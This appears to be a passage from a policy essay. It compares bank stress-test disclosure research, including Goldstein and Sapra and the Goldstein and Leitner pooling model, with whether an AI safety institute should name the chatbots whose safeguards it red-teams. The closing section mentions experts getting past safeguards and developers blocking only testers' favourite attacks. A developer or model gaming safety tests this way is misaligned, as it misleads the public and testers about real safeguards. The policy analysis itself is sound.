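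In 2010 the European supervisors switched to publishing results for individual banks, partly because investors had responded so well to the American results. In *Publication of the results of the EU-wide stress-testing exercise* (2010), CEBS, the ECB and the European Commission welcomed the release of each bank's capital position and estimated losses. The banks or their national supervisors published the figures first, and CEBS then put them on its website. Five Spanish banks, one German and one Greek fell below the pass mark of 6%, according to ForexLive, a financial news site. The 91 banks together would still have had a capital ratio of 9.2%.

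Allied Irish Bank passed the tests, which a vice-president of the European Central Bank called "severe, rigorous and very comprehensive", but later needed a bailout. Ellahie compared tested banks with similar companies and found that the announcements of the 2010 and 2011 tests had no clear effect on how uncertain investors were or how unequally they were informed. One possible reason, he suggested, was that investors thought the tests too lenient.

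In 2011 the supervisors published 3,200 data points, up from 142, including each bank's loans by country and type of borrower. After the results, the gap between better- and worse-informed investors appeared to narrow, but uncertainty about the banks' value grew. Ellahie could not tell whether poor information or Europe's worsening debt crisis caused that growth. The loan figures did help to predict share prices and the cost of insuring banks' debts. They were more useful than the pass-or-fail results, since another bank, Dexia, passed the test and then needed a bailout.

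Other studies suggest that investors' trust in a test matters a good deal. *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* (2015), an International Monetary Fund working paper, compares American and European tests from 2009 to 2013. Tests typically raised the share prices of the banks involved. The first American test had a strong effect, which shrank in later American tests. Among the European tests, only the one in 2011 produced a significant fall. The paper concludes that how supervisors govern a test can matter more to investors than the pass mark or the amount of data they release. Heitz and Wheeler reviewed studies of this kind and described the findings on how much investors learned as mixed.

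### What economists expect names to do

*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) sets out the main arguments on both sides. One argument for naming banks is that it lets lenders charge each bank for its own risk. Suppose two banks each borrow £10 billion, and lenders lose an average of 1% a year on loans to the sound bank and 5% on loans to the weak one. If lenders can't tell which is which, they have to charge both 3% to cover their losses, so the sound bank pays £200 million a year too much and the weak bank £200 million too little. Once supervisors publish the results by name, the weak bank has to pay for all of its risk, which gives it a reason to reduce that risk.

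Publication also puts pressure on supervisors, who might otherwise quietly let a weak bank carry on. Goldstein and Sapra thought the American test of 2009 succeeded largely for this reason. The supervisors had explained in advance what a bank needed in order to pass, and what they and the bank would do if it failed.

The case against naming is that banks can insure one another against bad luck only while nobody knows which of them are unlucky. Goldstein and Sapra describe a model of this from Goldstein and Leitner's *Stress tests and information disclosure* (2018). In a simplified version, each of four banks suffers extra damage if its assets are worth less than £100 billion, perhaps because depositors panic. The supervisor knows what each bank's assets are worth, but the banks don't.

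In a good year the four banks' assets are worth £135 billion, £115 billion, £95 billion and £75 billion. The average is £105 billion, so the banks can agree to pool their assets and take £105 billion each, and none falls short. If the supervisor publishes the four values before they agree, the two strong banks have no reason to share, so the two weak ones fall short.

In a bad year the values are £120 billion, £100 billion, £80 billion and £60 billion, averaging £90 billion. Pooling everything would leave all four banks below the threshold, so they don't pool and two fall short. If the supervisor publishes every value, the weaker two still fall short. But if it reveals only which bank is the weakest, the other three can pool safely, because their average is exactly £100 billion.

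| What the supervisor publishes | Banks that fall short in the good year | Banks that fall short in the bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Which bank is weakest | 1 | 1 |
| Every bank's value | 2 | 2 |

This matches an earlier version of the paper, in which Goldstein and Leitner found that it was best to disclose nothing in normal times and something in bad times. The example is simpler than the full model, in which luck can still change a bank's value after the test, so even strong banks have a reason to insure themselves. If banks know their own strength, the best ones may refuse to pool until the supervisor reveals more. In the published version, full disclosure is best under some conditions.

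Under partial disclosure in this model, the supervisor sorts the banks into two groups and names the banks in each, so they are not anonymous. If it published only an average of £90 billion, like the European figures of 2009, the three stronger banks would not know which others they could safely pool with.

Runs are another danger. A bank lends for years but must repay many depositors on demand, so even a sound bank can fail if enough of them withdraw at once. Each creditor therefore tries to predict what the others will do, and all of them have seen the published result. Goldstein and Sapra use a model by Morris and Shin to show that this can lead creditors to give the published result too much weight. If a creditor's own information about a bank is exactly as accurate as the supervisor's, each should get half the weight on accuracy alone. But if that creditor cares equally about being right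 and about acting like everyone else, the published result gets two-thirds (1 ÷ 1.5). A mistake in it then does more damage than it would if creditors weighed the result only by its accuracy.

Named results can also lead banks to focus on passing the test instead of managing their risks. A manager might sell assets just before the test, or choose loans that look good in the supervisor's calculations but earn less in the long run. If every bank copies the supervisor's model, they will all miss the risks it misses. Goldstein and Sapra recommend that supervisors keep the full model secret. They add that aggregated results make banks less tempted to game the test, because one bank can do little to change the total.

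Publication may also leave supervisors less well informed. Traders have less reason to investigate a bank if the government is about to publish its test results, so supervisors learn less from share prices. Banks may also be less open with supervisors. The presentation *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* warns that releasing the results of routine examinations could make it harder for supervisors to collect information.

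Goldstein and Sapra favour disclosure overall because they believe it makes the financial system more stable, and they think aggregates are often enough for that purpose. Supervisors who want to put pressure on individual banks have to name them, and should then publish the details of each bank's risks, make sure the results are reliable, and announce what will happen next along with any bad news.

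Some people dispute the case for aggregates. In 2020 the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from an analysis of how they would cope with Covid-19. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti argued in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that this would weaken the credibility of the whole system, since disclosure was the main point of such a test.

### What carries over to AI testing

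Bank supervisors can compel banks to take part in stress tests. In 2009 the US government required every bank with assets over $100 billion to do so, and American law now requires annual tests and publication of the results. Unlike a bank, a developer with a bad result can avoid the next test by refusing to give AISI its next model. The bank studies therefore can't show how many developers would accept being named.

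Bank stress tests lend some support to the argument that anonymity helps cooperation. Supervisors rely on information from the banks even when they have legal powers over them, and economists expect banks to share less of it if it will become public. The effect would probably be stronger in AI, where taking part is voluntary. These are still predictions from theory, because the studies of the 2009 and 2010 tests measured how investors reacted, not how frankly banks spoke to their supervisors.

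The banking literature gives less support to "commercial sensitivities", one of the British government's reasons for not discussing which models it tests. Goldstein and Sapra mostly set aside the harm disclosure does to a company's competitive position, because its rivals gain roughly what it loses. If customers leave a chatbot with weak safeguards for a better one, the first chatbot's maker loses money but the public is no worse off. The commercial objection matters to the public mainly if the company responds by withholding access, so it is another form of the argument about cooperation.

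In Goldstein and Leitner's model, two banks worth £120 billion and £80 billion can pool their assets and both be safe. Nothing in AI corresponds closely to this pool. Two chatbots can't average their defences, and an attacker will use the one with weaker safeguards. The model's argument for hiding individual banks' results therefore has little bearing on whether to hide the names of AI models.

A bank run has no close counterpart in AI either, because customers who leave a chatbot don't make it more dangerous for those who stay, whereas departing depositors put the remaining ones at greater risk. The nearest equivalent is a published result that guides attackers to a weak product. The institute could reduce that danger by naming the product only after it has been fixed, much as supervisors might wait to name a bank until it has a plan to raise capital.

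Banks and AI developers may both be tempted to improve only what the test measures. A developer could, for example, block the testers' favourite attacks and neglect others. Naming models increases this temptation because it makes a good score more valuable. Aggregating results reduces it, but also reduces the public reward for real improvements. The institute's secret test tasks offer some protection whether or not it names the models.

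The advice to name only when results are reliable also applies to AI. Customers and journalists may treat an official score as more exact than it is, even when it rests on only ten attempts. The institute could adapt Goldstein and Leitner's groups by naming models but placing them in broad bands, for example by whether an expert needed more or less than an hour to get past the safeguards. Bands would discourage readers from making too much of small differences, but would still show attackers which products were weaker.

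The public might also learn more from named AI results than investors learned from named bank results. Professional investors had already worked out which American banks were in trouble. Few people choosing a chatbot have the time or skill to test its safeguards, so without the institute's results they have less information than those investors had. But they may be less likely than investors to read the results and act on them.

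Names also let outsiders check the tester, and this benefit doesn't depend on compulsion, share prices or bank runs. CEBS named Allied Irish Bank among the banks that passed its 2010 European test, so when the bank later needed a bailout, everyone could see that the test had been too lenient. If CEBS had published only totals, as it did the year before, the bailout would have been much weaker evidence against the test. Similarly, if the institute reports that an unnamed model resisted attack for seven hours and criminals later break into a chatbot in minutes, outsiders can't tell whether the institute's test missed something or covered a different product.
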